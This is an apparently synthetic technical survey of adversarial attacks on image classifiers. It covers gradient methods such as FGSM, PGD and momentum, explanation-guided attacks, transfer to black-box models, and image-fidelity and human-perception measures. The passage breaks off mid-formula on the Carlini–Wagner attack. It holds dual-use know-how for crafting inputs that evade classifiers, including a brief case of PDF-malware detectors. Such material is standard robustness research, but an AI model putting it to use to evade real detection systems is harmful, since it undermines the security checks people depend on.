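# Explanation-guided adversarial attacks on image classifiers, and the trade-off between success, transfer and image fidelity

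## Image classifiers, adversarial images and explanation signals

An image classifier is a program, today nearly always a neural network, that takes a picture and returns a label such as "tabby cat" or "fire engine". An adversarial image is a picture that someone has deliberately altered so that the classifier gets the label wrong while a person still sees the original content. The difference between the two pictures is called the perturbation, and it can be too faint to see. Researchers make adversarial images to find a model's weak points before someone else does, and to study what the model has learned from its training data.

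Making an adversarial image requires choosing which pixels to change and in which direction. Standard methods base this choice on the gradient of the model's error. A second family of methods also uses explanation signals, which are quantities researchers compute to learn what drives a model's answer, such as a heat map over the image or a score for each pixel.

### From pixels to probabilities

A colour image is a grid of numbers, three per pixel (red, green and blue), running from 0 to 255 or rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, has 150,528 of them. In a convolutional network, the older of the two main designs, each layer slides small filters over the output of the layer before it and produces feature maps, grids of numbers that record where in the picture some pattern occurs. Vision transformers, the newer design, cut the picture into patches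 and pass information between them. In both designs the last layer gives one raw score per class, the logit $z_c$, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

Softmax turns logits of 5, 3 and 1 into probabilities of about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. The loss measures how far these probabilities are from the correct label. The usual choice is cross-entropy, $J(x,y) = -\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability the classifier gives to the correct label $y$ of image $x$. In this example, the loss is 0.14 if the first class is correct and 4.1 if the third is.

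During training, an algorithm computes how the loss changes with each weight of the network and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and differentiates the loss with respect to the pixels. The resulting gradient, $\nabla_x J$, has one entry for each of the image's 150,528 numbers. For small changes, the sign of an entry indicates whether raising that number raises or lowers the loss, and its size indicates how steeply. A single backward pass through the network computes all the entries.

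### The attack problem and the gradient methods

Most attacks on classifiers are attempts to maximise the loss while keeping the altered image close to the original.

$$\max_{x^*} J(x^*, y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x^* - x\|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

The norm in the constraint is the largest change to any single value, and $\epsilon$ is the perturbation budget. With a budget of 16/255, no value can change by more than 16 of the 255 brightness steps. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) kept most experiments at or below 16 steps because people perceive such a change as slight noise, if at all.

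An untargeted attack maximises the loss on the correct label, and any wrong label counts as success. In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses a wrong label and minimises the loss on it. On ImageNet, the 1,000-class photo collection used in most of this research, an untargeted attack may only change the label from one breed of sled dog to another. Kurakin and colleagues therefore also targeted the class that the network rated least likely, which produces errors such as a dog labelled as an airplane.

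The simplest method takes one step. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

$$x^* = x + \epsilon \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x J(x,y))$$

Each value moves up or down by the full budget, depending on the sign. Goodfellow and colleagues use a linear model to explain why such a crude step works. If the model has $n$ inputs and weights of average size $m$, a perturbation that follows the signs of the weights shifts the score by $\epsilon m n$. This shift grows with $n$ even though the budget per pixel stays fixed. With 150,528 inputs, an average weight of 0.001 and a budget of 16/255, the score moves by about 9.4, far more than the gaps between the logits above. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out. Goodfellow and colleagues hypothesised that neural networks behave linearly enough to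 have the same weakness. With a budget of 0.25 on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, a maxout network misclassified 89.4% of their adversarial images, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

Real networks are only roughly linear, and the approximation gets worse as the step gets longer. The iterative version, I-FGSM, which Kurakin and colleagues introduced as the "basic iterative method", takes many small steps of size $\alpha$, recomputes the gradient each time and clips the result back into the budget:

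$$x^*_{t+1} = \text{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\{x^*_t + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x J(x^*_t, y))\}$$

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is almost the same procedure as I-FGSM. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the clipping as a projection onto the set of allowed images and started the search from random points inside that set. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), which documents a library of attack code, treats I-FGSM as PGD without the random start. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD 100,000 times on each of several test images and found that the final loss values clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying on the loss gradient alone would do much better. As far as that holds, an explanation signal can add little to success on the attacked model, so its benefits would have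 to lie elsewhere, such as in transfer or image fidelity. They also used PGD in adversarial training, which adjusts the model's weights to minimise the loss on perturbations chosen to maximise it, and which is still the standard defence.

The fourth method adds memory. In MI-FGSM, from Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, each step follows a running sum of past gradients:

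$$g_{t+1} = \mu \cdot g_t + \frac{\nabla_x J(x^*_t,y)}{\|\nabla_x J(x^*_t,y)\|_1}, \qquad x^*_{t+1} = x^*_t + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}(g_{t+1})$$

The decay factor $\mu$ sets how much weight earlier steps get. When $\mu$ is zero, the method is the same as I-FGSM. The best value in their tests was about 1, which weights all earlier steps equally. Summing over the steps smooths the update direction and carries the search past poor local maxima.

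### What the attacker can reach

All four formulas need the gradient, which requires access to the model's internals. Attacks with this access are white-box, and all others are black-box. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) divides black-box attacks by what the target model returns to the attacker. In score-based query attacks, the target returns its logits or probabilities for each submitted image, while in decision-based query attacks it returns only the label. Both can take a great many queries.

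A transfer attack needs no queries to the target model. The attacker builds the adversarial image on a surrogate model, to which they have full access, and then presents it to the target. Dong and colleagues explain that these images transfer because different networks learn similar, though not identical, decision boundaries around the same picture. Using several surrogates at once helps considerably. When they averaged the logits of three models and ran MI-FGSM against the average, a fourth model, Inception v3, misclassified 87.9% of the resulting images.

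### The explanation signals

Confidence is the loosest case. It is the probability $p_y$, or else the logit margin,

$$z_y - \max_{c \neq y} z_c,$$

which is the lead of the correct class over its nearest rival. With logits of 5, 3 and 1 the margin is 2, and the classifier errs once it falls below zero. Strictly speaking confidence is an output of the model and explains nothing. It tells an attacker how far off a mistake is, without a word on which pixels matter.

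The saliency gradient does say which pixels. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, differentiated the logit of a class with respect to the image and, for the pixel in row $i$ and column $j$, kept the largest magnitude over the colour channels $r$:

$$M_{ij} = \max_r \left| \frac{\partial z_c}{\partial x_{ijr}} \right|$$

A high value marks a pixel where a small change has a large effect on the class score. Related work on visualising whole classes preferred the logit to the probability, since the probability of a class can rise just because the scores of other classes fall.

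Grad-CAM works deeper in the network, on the feature maps $A^k$ of the last convolutional layer. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, average the gradient of the class score over the $Z$ positions of each map to get a weight, then add up the weighted maps and drop negative values (the ReLU function):

$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial z_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L = \text{ReLU}\left(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\right)$$

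The weight measures how much a feature counts towards the class, and the sum shows where the important features are active. The heat map is coarse. For the VGG network it has 14 by 14 cells, each corresponding to a block of 16 by 16 pixels in a 224-pixel image. Papers on attacks often call such heat maps "attention maps".

Both of these signals look only at the slope at the image itself, which can mislead. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a one-variable example: a function that rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat afterwards. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, although $x$ is the only thing that could have produced the output. Their remedy, integrated gradients, adds up the slopes along a straight line from a neutral baseline $x'$, usually a black image, to the actual input. For a model output $F$ (here the probability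 of the class), the score of input $i$ is

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + a(x-x'))}{\partial x_i}\, da$$

In the example, this gives $x$ a score of 1, which is the entire output. In general, the scores sum to the difference between the output at the image and the output at the baseline, a property called completeness. Computing the scores takes 20 to 300 passes through the network instead of one.

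SHAP values come from game theory. Start with the model's average output, reveal the features of the image one at a time, and note how much the expected output changes at each reveal. The SHAP value of a feature is its change averaged over every possible order. In the formula of Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, with $M$ features, $S$ a set of features already revealed and $f_x(S)$ the expected output given that set,

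$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\left[f_x(S \cup \{i\}) - f_x(S)\right]$$

The number of feature sets grows exponentially with the number of features, so in practice Shapley values are approximated, often by treating patches of pixels as single features. Kernel SHAP, one of Lundberg and Lee's approximations, needs only the model's outputs, so an attacker limited to queries could in principle use it. The saliency gradient, Grad-CAM and integrated gradients all require access to the model's internals, which in a transfer attack means the surrogate's internals.

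Attribution scores such as SHAP values measure how much each feature contributed to the current output, while the gradient measures how much the output would change if a feature changed slightly. The two can rank pixels differently, which matters to an attacker. For a linear model with independent features, the SHAP value is $w_j(x_j - E[x_j])$, the weight times the feature's difference from its average. Suppose the score is $2x_1 + 0.5x_2$, both pixels average 0.5, and the image has $x_1 = 0.6$ and $x_2 = 1.0$. The SHAP values are 0.2 and 0.25, which ranks the second pixel first, but the gradients are 2 and 0.5, which ranks the first pixel first. With a budget of 0.1 per pixel, the attacker can change the score four times as much through the first pixel as through the second.

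### Why explanation and attack are close relatives

Even so, both ask which inputs the output depends on most, and at the simplest level they use the same numbers. Differentiating the cross-entropy loss gives

$$\nabla_x J = \sum_c p_c \nabla_x z_c - \nabla_x z_y,$$

a weighted mix of the very gradients from which saliency maps come. FGSM keeps the signs of this mix and discards the sizes. A saliency map keeps sizes and discards signs. That is one plain reason to expect that a sign-based attack, which treats every pixel alike, might gain from a map.

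Counterfactual explanations are the type of explanation most closely related to adversarial examples. They explain a decision by giving the nearest input that would have changed it, such as a salary €5,000 higher that would have got a loan approved. Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, notes that both can be found by minimising the distance from the original input plus a penalty for missing the desired output. Researchers disagree on how similar the two are. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, call them formally equivalent and attribute the difference to meaning. Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, find that they are equivalent under certain conditions and derive bounds on how far apart the solutions can otherwise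 be. Freiesleben sees two formal differences: an adversarial example must be misclassified, and a counterfactual must be as close as possible to the original, while an adversarial example need only be close enough. This disagreement matters little for image attacks because the search is the same either way.

Adversarial attacks can also be used to produce and evaluate explanations. *ABE* (2025) proposes using successful adversarial images as reference inputs for attribution, much as integrated gradients uses a black image. *Evaluations and Methods for Explanation through Robustness Analysis* (2020) tests explanations by perturbing the features they rank highest. If those features matter, a small perturbation confined to them should be enough to change the prediction. An explanation-guided attack assumes that the explanation has identified the features that matter, so it fails if the explanation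 is poor.

An explanation-guided attack may also do worse if the explanation goes out of date. *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that perturbations too small to notice can shift a saliency map considerably, so a map from the clean image may no longer fit after a few steps. Selvaraju and colleagues had reported that Grad-CAM is robust to adversarial images, so the problem is probably worse for some maps than for others.

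### Success, transfer and fidelity

An attacker would like three things at once: success on the model at hand, transfer to models never seen, and fidelity, meaning an image that stays close to the original by some metric or to the human eye. The first two already pull apart in the basic methods. Dong and colleagues built adversarial images on Inception v3 from 1,000 ImageNet pictures, with a budget of 16 on the 0–255 scale, and measured these success rates in percent:

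| Attack | Inception v3 (surrogate) | Inception v4 | ResNet-152 | Inception-ResNet v2, adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 72.3 | 28.2 | 25.3 | 4.8 |
| I-FGSM | 100.0 | 22.8 | 16.2 | 4.1 |
| MI-FGSM | 100.0 | 48.8 | 35.6 | 7.8 |

Iterating the attack makes it succeed almost always on the surrogate model but less often on other models. The proposed explanation is overfitting, in which the search exploits a quirk of the surrogate's decision boundary that other models lack. Wang and colleagues' benchmark shows the same pattern. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, I-FGSM succeeded on 99.6% of images against ResNet-50 itself, 36.5% against VGG-16 and 7.5% against a vision transformer. Adding momentum raised the last two figures to 57.9% and 14.5%, so the attack still failed on most images against the transformer.

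Image fidelity suffers mainly when an attack has to transfer. When Dong and colleagues varied the per-pixel budget from 1 to 40, the iterative attacks soon reached 100% success on the surrogate, while success on ResNet-152 kept rising roughly in line with the budget. An attacker who wants transfer therefore has a reason to use a larger budget, but too large a budget ruins the image. Kurakin and colleagues found that FGSM drove accuracy close to zero at a budget of 128, by which point people could not recognise the pictures either. Perturbations can also differ in visibility under the same budget. Dong and colleagues suggest that momentum may transfer better partly because its steadier steps produce a larger total perturbation within the same per-pixel budget.

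Explanation signals might improve both transfer and image fidelity. If different models rely on the same parts of an image, an attack on those parts should transfer, and changing only those parts leaves the rest of the image intact. But in FGSM, the shift in the score grows with the number of pixels changed, so an attacker who changes only a tenth of them loses about nine-tenths of the effect, unless the signal identifies pixels with far more than average weight.

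## How attack success, transfer and visible change are measured

Larger perturbations transfer better, so a success rate means little without a measure of visible change. In *Measuring the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, Petrov and Hospedales (2019) ran FGSM on a combination of two VGG networks and then clipped the results to different distances from the original images. The clipped images fooled 49% of the tested models on average when each value could change by at most 10 brightness levels, and 90% when the limit was 70. Papers differ in how they measure success and visible change.

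### Which images count

Suppose an attacker perturbs 1,000 images. Before the attack, the target model misclassifies 200 of them. Afterwards it misclassifies 500: 180 of the original 200, and 320 of the 800 it used to get right. The surrogate misclassifies 600 of the adversarial images, and 400 of those also fool the target. Three different success rates follow from the same experiment:

| Images counted | Calculation | Success rate |
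|---|---|---|
| All images | 500 / 1,000 | 50% |
| Images the target classified correctly before the attack | 320 / 800 | 40% |
| Adversarial images that fool the surrogate | 400 / 600 | 67% |

The 50% figure includes mistakes the model was already making. Inception v3 labels about 78% of ImageNet's test pictures correctly, so an "attack" that returned every picture unchanged would score about 22% against it. The simplest correction is to subtract the error rate on clean images, which leaves 30 percentage points in the example. *Latent Magic* (Zheng, 2023) divides the loss of accuracy by the original accuracy, which gives (80 − 50) / 80, or 37.5%. This is a little below 40% because the perturbation also corrected 20 of the model's original mistakes.

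Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, count an image as an adversarial example only if the model classified the original correctly. Otherwise, an attacker could claim success without changing the image. They also exclude images with more than one valid label, because a model can switch from one correct label to another.

The 67% figure is the "fooling rate" used in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Transferability* (Yu, Gu and colleagues, 2023). If $P$ adversarial images fool the surrogate and $Q$ of those also fool the target, the fooling rate is $Q/P$. This separates transfer from success on the surrogate, but it can make a weak attack look strong. An attack that fools the surrogate on 10 images out of 1,000, and the target on 9 of those 10, has a fooling rate of 90%. This hardly affects Yu and colleagues' results for ResNet-50, because eight of the nine attacks they ran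 on it fooled it on more than 99% of images.

Many researchers avoid the problem by selecting the images beforehand. Petrov and Hospedales used 496 pictures that all five of their models classified correctly with a confidence of at least 0.98. Such pictures lie far from the decision boundary, so success rates on them are probably lower than on a random sample. Yu and colleagues used 5,000 ImageNet pictures that all seven of their surrogates classified correctly. They did not apply this filter to the eleven other models that served only as targets, so the success rates for those models may include some pictures that were misclassified even before the attack.

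The choice of target models matters even more and can change the ranking of attacks. LinBP skips nonlinear layers when it computes gradients, while SGM favours gradients that pass through skip connections. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, LinBP had a higher fooling rate than SGM on VGG-16 (91.5% against 85.4%) but a lower one on the vision transformer ViT-B/16 (9.5% against 13.4%). Yu and colleagues' strictest protocol counts an image as a success only if it fools every target, and they found no image that transferred to all the popular models.

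Attacks compute pixel values as decimals, while common image files store them as whole numbers from 0 to 255. Petrov and Hospedales point out that rounding the values to save the image can undo a very small perturbation, so they measured success on rounded images.

### Norms and PSNR

Let $\delta = x^* - x$ be the perturbation, with $n$ values. The three usual norms are

$$\|\delta\|_0 = \#\{i : \delta_i \neq 0\}, \qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}, \qquad \|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|.$$

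L0 counts the changed values (some authors count pixels instead), regardless of how much they changed. The usual perturbation budget limits L-infinity, which is the largest change to any value, so altering one pixel by 100 levels counts the same as altering every pixel by 100. L2 depends on both the number and the size of the changes. In a 224×224 RGB image scaled from 0 to 1, changing all 150,528 values by 16/255 gives an L2 norm of 24.3, while changing a single value by that amount gives 0.06.

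None of the three norms accounts for where the changed pixels are or whether they form a pattern. All three also overstate the visible change when a picture is slightly shifted or rotated. In *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) give the example of two small photographs, one of a dog and one of a horse, after a slight shift and rotation. A person sees the same animals, but at least 3,010 of the 3,072 values differ, and the L-infinity distance is at least 0.87 out of a possible 1. Conversely, *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) notes that removing a few important edges can alter what people see while the norm stays small.

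The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) expresses the mean squared error in decibels, and higher values mean a closer match:

$$\text{PSNR} = 10\log_{10}\frac{255^2}{\text{MSE}}, \qquad \text{MSE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \delta_i^2$$

If every value changes by 16 levels, the mean squared error is 256 and the PSNR is 24.05 dB. This is the lowest PSNR possible with a budget of 16/255, because no perturbation within that budget has a larger squared error. If every value changes by 8 levels, the error is 64 and the PSNR is 30.07 dB, since halving the change always adds about 6 dB.

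For images of one size, PSNR is the L2 norm on a logarithmic scale, so it has the same weaknesses. Changing a quarter of the values by 16 levels gives 30.07 dB, the same as changing every value by 8 levels. Brightening a whole photograph by 16 levels and randomly raising or lowering each value by 16 levels both give 24.05 dB, although the brightened photograph looks almost normal.

### Measures designed to follow perception

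The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares small windows of the two images and averages the results. For two windows with means $m$ and $m'$, variances $v$ and $v'$, and covariance $c$,

$$\text{SSIM} = \frac{2mm' + C_1}{m^2 + m'^2 + C_1} \cdot \frac{2c + C_2}{v + v' + C_2},$$

with two small constants, $C_1$ and $C_2$, that prevent division by zero. The first fraction compares brightness, and the second compares contrast and pattern. Identical images score 1. Take a window with a mean brightness of 128 and a standard deviation of 16. With the usual constants, brightening it by 16 levels gives an SSIM of 0.99, while random noise of plus or minus 16 levels gives 0.69. The same noise scores 0.19 on a perfectly flat window and 0.97 on a busy one with a standard deviation of 60. This fits the common experience that grain shows in a clear sky and disappears in foliage.

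SSIM still depends on pixels lining up. Sharif and colleagues measured only 0.36 between the horse photograph and its slightly moved copy. When they replaced the face in a portrait of the actress Judi Dench with Daniel Craig's, the result scored 0.95 against the original. Adding uniform noise to the original portrait gave 0.87, so the noisy copy counted as less similar to it than the version with a different face.

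Delta E measures colour difference. It converts each pixel to a colour space such as CIELAB, whose designers tried to make equal distances look equally different, and measures the distance there. In the original version,

$$\Delta E = \sqrt{(\Delta L)^2 + (\Delta a)^2 + (\Delta b)^2},$$

where $L$ is lightness, $a$ runs from green to red and $b$ from blue to yellow. Later versions add corrections. This repairs one defect of the norms, which treat the three colour channels alike. On a grey pixel, a small change in green alters the brightness about ten times as much as the same change in blue. But Delta E works pixel by pixel, so its average over an image says nothing about spatial pattern.

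LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) passes both images through a trained network, such as AlexNet, and compares the internal features at several layers:

$$d(x,x^*) = \sum_l \frac{1}{H_l W_l}\sum_{h,w}\left\| w_l \odot \left(f^l_{hw}(x) - f^l_{hw}(x^*)\right)\right\|_2^2$$

Here $f^l_{hw}$ is the normalised feature vector at one position of layer $l$, which has $H_l$ by $W_l$ positions. The weights $w_l$ come from fitting the distance to people's judgements of which of two distorted patches looks closer to an original. A distance of zero means no difference.

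The Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares two sets of images instead of two images. It passes both sets through an Inception network, fits a Gaussian distribution to the features of each set, and measures the distance between the two distributions:

$$\text{FID} = \|\mu_R-\mu_G\|^2 + \text{Tr}\left(\Sigma_R+\Sigma_G-2(\Sigma_R\Sigma_G)^{1/2}\right)$$

The means $\mu$ and covariances $\Sigma$ are those of the original set $R$ and the altered set $G$. Researchers mostly use FID to judge image generators, whose pictures have no individual originals. FID is seriously limited for adversarial images because it doesn't compare each altered image with its original. If an attack shuffled the photographs, replacing each with a different one from the same set, the FID would be zero.

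### Metrics that can themselves be fooled

LPIPS and FID rely on neural networks, which adversarial images can fool. Zheng argues that FID fails when the attacked classifier is an Inception network, because the attack distorts the features used to compute FID. He extends this objection to LPIPS, incorrectly claiming that it compares distributions of images. LPIPS compares pairs of images, but it still depends on a neural network.

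Alfarra, Pérez and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Quality Measures for GANs*, showed how badly FID can fail. They used PGD to push the Inception features of each ImageNet picture away from the originals, changing each pixel value by at most 0.01, or about 2.5 of 255 levels. The pictures looked the same, but the FID between the two sets rose from 0 to about 7,900. They also adjusted random noise until its features matched those of a real photograph. The resulting images still looked like noise, yet their FID against ImageNet was 1.05. For comparison, StyleGANv2, then a leading image generator, scored 2.65 against its training set of face photographs.

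Their remedy is R-FID, which uses an adversarially trained Inception network. With R-FID, the same attack at a limit of 0.01 scored only 4.5, below the 16.65 for moderate random noise. But at a limit of 0.03, about 8 pixel levels, the attack scored 264.6, above the 198.3 for very heavy noise with a standard deviation of 0.4. Transfer attacks commonly use twice that limit, so R-FID does not solve the problem for them.

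The evidence on LPIPS is better. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) compared it with human judgements of images from seven kinds of attack, each at three strengths. The AlexNet version correlated with how easily people noticed the change at $r = 0.94$. A plain distance between network features can be a much worse measure of visibility, as Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019) found in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* Participants strengthened a change to a photograph of a macaw until they noticed it. At that point the median distance between Inception v3 features was 1.8 for scattered red dots and 13.6 for a PGD perturbation. The two were equally visible, but the researchers had built the PGD perturbation against Inception v3 itself, which is the case Zheng describes. Computing the metric with a network unrelated to the surrogate is a sensible precaution.

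When an ordinary attack is not optimized against FID, any error in FID is likely to overstate the visible change. Scores are less reliable for attacks that include a network-based metric in their loss, because such attacks may improve the score while the change stays visible.

### What people notice

Sharif and colleagues tested whether a small norm guarantees that people still see the same thing. They showed 399 participants thumbnails of handwritten digits or of objects from the CIFAR-10 collection and asked them to choose one of ten labels. Separate groups saw the originals, adversarial images meant to look unchanged, and images of similar norm that the researchers had designed to mislead people as well as the model. The average accuracy, in percent, was:

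| Size of change | Originals | Adversarial images | Designed to mislead people too |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0: 4–5% of pixels (digits) | 95 | 97 | 3 |
| L2: 6 (objects) | 93 | 89 | 57 |
| L-infinity: 0.1, about 26/255 (objects) | 91 | 79 | 36 |

The last column shows what the norms permit, which ordinary attacks need not approach. For the digits, a team member edited the pictures by hand. But in the L-infinity test, even the normal adversarial images lowered people's accuracy by 12 points. The thumbnails were about 30 pixels wide and the L-infinity limit exceeded the usual 16/255, so the drop should be smaller on full-size photographs.

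Recognising the object is also an easy standard, since a person can recognise a cat even when the noise is visible. Sen and colleagues directly measured when people notice a change. They recruited 68 people and kept the 42 who passed all attention checks. Each participant pressed a key to strengthen a change to a photograph of a panda, a macaw or a cat until the change became just noticeable. If $s$ values all change by the same amount $a$, the p-norm is $a s^{1/p}$. So if any p-norm matches human perception, two such changes to the same number of values should become noticeable at the same $a$.

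When 288 red values changed at random places in the cat photograph, the median participant noticed at 62 levels, compared with 37 when the changes lay around the eyes. An explanation-guided attack may therefore be easier to notice if its saliency map directs the changes to an animal's face, because people look there too. Restricting a perturbation to one region can also make it easier to see. In the panda photograph, participants noticed a change to a central square at a median of 6 levels and a change to the entire picture only at 9.5, perhaps because the square had a visible edge.

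Sen and colleagues also tested SSIM, the Inception feature distance and the earth mover's distance, which compares how pixel values are distributed. None of these measures stayed constant across the images whose changes people could only just notice. The L3 norm, which sums cubes instead of squares, came closest. Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues (2019) likewise report in *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification* that the norms do not correlate with human judgement, and they published a database of human scores for testing fifteen alternatives. In the experiment with the three photographs, participants could always go back to the original, which made changes easier to notice than they would be in practice.

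Later studies from neighbouring fields give some idea of how visible the usual budgets are. *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025) perturbs portraits so that image generators cannot learn a person's face from them. Participants spotted changes of 16/255 with 88.3% accuracy and did no better than chance at 4/255. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), which attacks models that process both images and text, reports less detection. When participants sorted 25 altered and 25 clean pictures, they flagged 42% of the altered ones at 16/255 and 27.4% at 8/255. Faces have large smooth areas where noise shows, which may explain part of the difference. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) used 8/255, half the budget of most transfer experiments,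 to show its participants what a highly perturbed image looks like.

How visible the changes are depends on the attack as well as its budget. In a second test in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, ten participants each saw ten images from each of four attacks, all with a budget of 16 levels, and picked the 20 they thought most perturbed. They picked 84% of the images from one attack, 54% from another and about 30% from each of the other two. All 40 images were adversarial and each participant had to pick half, so the four rates had to average 50%. The rates are useful for ranking the attacks, but a rate of 30% does not mean that 70% of the images would pass inspection. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images*, also found large differences in visibility under the same L-infinity limit, with nearly all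 transfer attacks more visible than plain PGD.

Some attacks drop the norm limit and alter colours or textures in ways meant to look natural. Only people can judge these properly, and studies that asked them conflict. In *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* (2019), 598 online workers saw an original and an altered image together for three seconds and chose the more realistic one. They chose the altered image 47.6% of the time for a colour attack and 43.3% for a texture attack, where 50% would mean that they could not tell the difference. Fazlija and colleagues later tested three colour attacks and three attacks based on image generators with 346 participants screened for colour blindness and attention. All six attacks failed the test, which requires the average rating of altered images to stay within 0.2 points of the average for real ones. The two studies used different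 attacks and questions, but the later one had stronger controls, so its result is the safer guide to whether unrestricted changes go unnoticed.

### Unfair comparisons between attacks

Even with sound measures, a comparison can unfairly favour one attack over another. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) reviewed 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers and reran some of them under the same conditions.

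Evaluations often unfairly give the new attack more information than its rivals. ODS-RGF, for example, uses surrogate models to reduce the number of queries to the target. It needed 1,242 queries on average, while Square Attack, a random search that uses no surrogates, needed 2,317. Suya and colleagues then let Square Attack use the same four surrogates by trying a transfer attack first and querying the target only for the images on which it failed. Square Attack's average fell to 117 queries with 100% success, while ODS-RGF succeeded on 97.7% of images. By the same logic, an attack that uses explanation signals from a surrogate should be compared with attacks that have full use of that surrogate.

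Another fault is comparing attacks after a fixed number of iterations, usually 10 for untargeted attacks and 40 for targeted ones, when many have not finished. In targeted attacks on DenseNet-201, the success rate of MIDI-FGSM, which adds momentum and random resizing to I-FGSM, rose from below 20% to nearly 80% when it ran for long enough. It looked slightly worse than SMI-FGSM at equal iterations but was better at equal running time, because each of its steps took about half as long. Suya and colleagues therefore recommend comparing attacks by running time. This matters for explanation-guided attacks, which often need extra computation to produce their explanations. Integrated gradients take at least 20 passes through the network, enough time for about 20 steps of I-FGSM.

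Attackers also have difficulty knowing when to stop iterating. In these experiments, success on the surrogate reached 100% almost immediately while success on the target kept rising, so an attacker who stops once the surrogate is wrong loses much of the transfer. The surrogate's loss is also an unreliable guide. Against an adversarially trained Inception v3, success peaked after about ten iterations even though the loss kept growing. A researcher who picks the best iteration by looking at the target uses information that a transfer attacker would not have.

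Finally, many tests are too easy to separate good attacks from mediocre ones. Almost every attack that Suya and colleagues ran came close to 100% success in untargeted tests on standard models with a generous budget. When they halved the budget to 8/255, some success rates fell below 60%, and on an adversarially trained target the best and worst attacks were about 30 points apart. They advise researchers to include targeted attacks, small budgets and adversarially trained targets. One hard test is not enough, because SMIMI-FGSM did well in most of their difficult settings but two other attacks beat it on a different adversarially trained model.

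## Pushing the model to higher confidence in the wrong class

The classifier computes its confidence on every pass, so an attacker can use it to decide when to stop with almost no extra computation. The attacker can stop as soon as the surrogate gives a wrong label, or continue until the surrogate is very confident in that label. Continuing doesn't increase success on the surrogate, which is already wrong, so any benefit has to come from fooling other models. It also usually requires a larger perturbation.

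### Going past the decision boundary

Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, argued for continuing. Their classifiers compute a single score $g(x)$, positive for malicious files and negative for legitimate ones. A score just below zero is enough to evade detection, but the defender can undo such an attack by moving the threshold slightly. They therefore push the score as low as a fixed distance allows:

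$$x^* = \arg\min_{x'} \hat{g}(x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad d(x', x) \le d_{\max}$$

Here $\hat{g}$ is the score of the classifier itself or of a surrogate. Like FGSM and PGD, this is a maximum-confidence attack, which fixes the largest allowed change and searches within that limit for the most confident mistake. A minimum-distance attack instead searches for the smallest change that produces a mistake.

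Biggio and colleagues first tried the attack on a linear classifier that separates handwritten 3s from 7s. They changed a 3 by 10 grey levels per step for 500 steps, or about 6.4 levels per pixel on average. The result looked only slightly like a 7, but the classifier reliably labelled it as one. In a test on PDF malware, where the attacker could add keywords but not remove them, 5 to 10 additions were enough to evade linear classifiers almost every time. Attacks built on a surrogate trained on only 100 files worked nearly as well. These tests don't show how much the extra confidence contributed, because they included no comparison with an attack that stopped at the decision boundary.

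This attack worked less well on neural networks, for a reason that also applies to image classifiers. Their score passes through a sigmoid function with slope $g(1-g)$, where $g$ now runs from 0 to 1. The slope is 0.25 at the boundary but only about 0.001 at $g = 0.999$, so for most malicious files the search stalled after a few steps. Biggio and colleagues restarted it by adding a term that pulls the file towards regions with many legitimate examples, though this made the route less direct and often required more changes.

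### The margin parameter kappa

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, made the degree of confidence adjustable. Their targeted attack minimises the distance from the original plus a penalty, with $t$ as the chosen wrong class:

$$\|x^*-x\|_2^2 + \lambda f(x^*), \qquad f(x^*) = \max\left(\max_{i \neq t} z_i - z_t,\; -\kappa\right)$$

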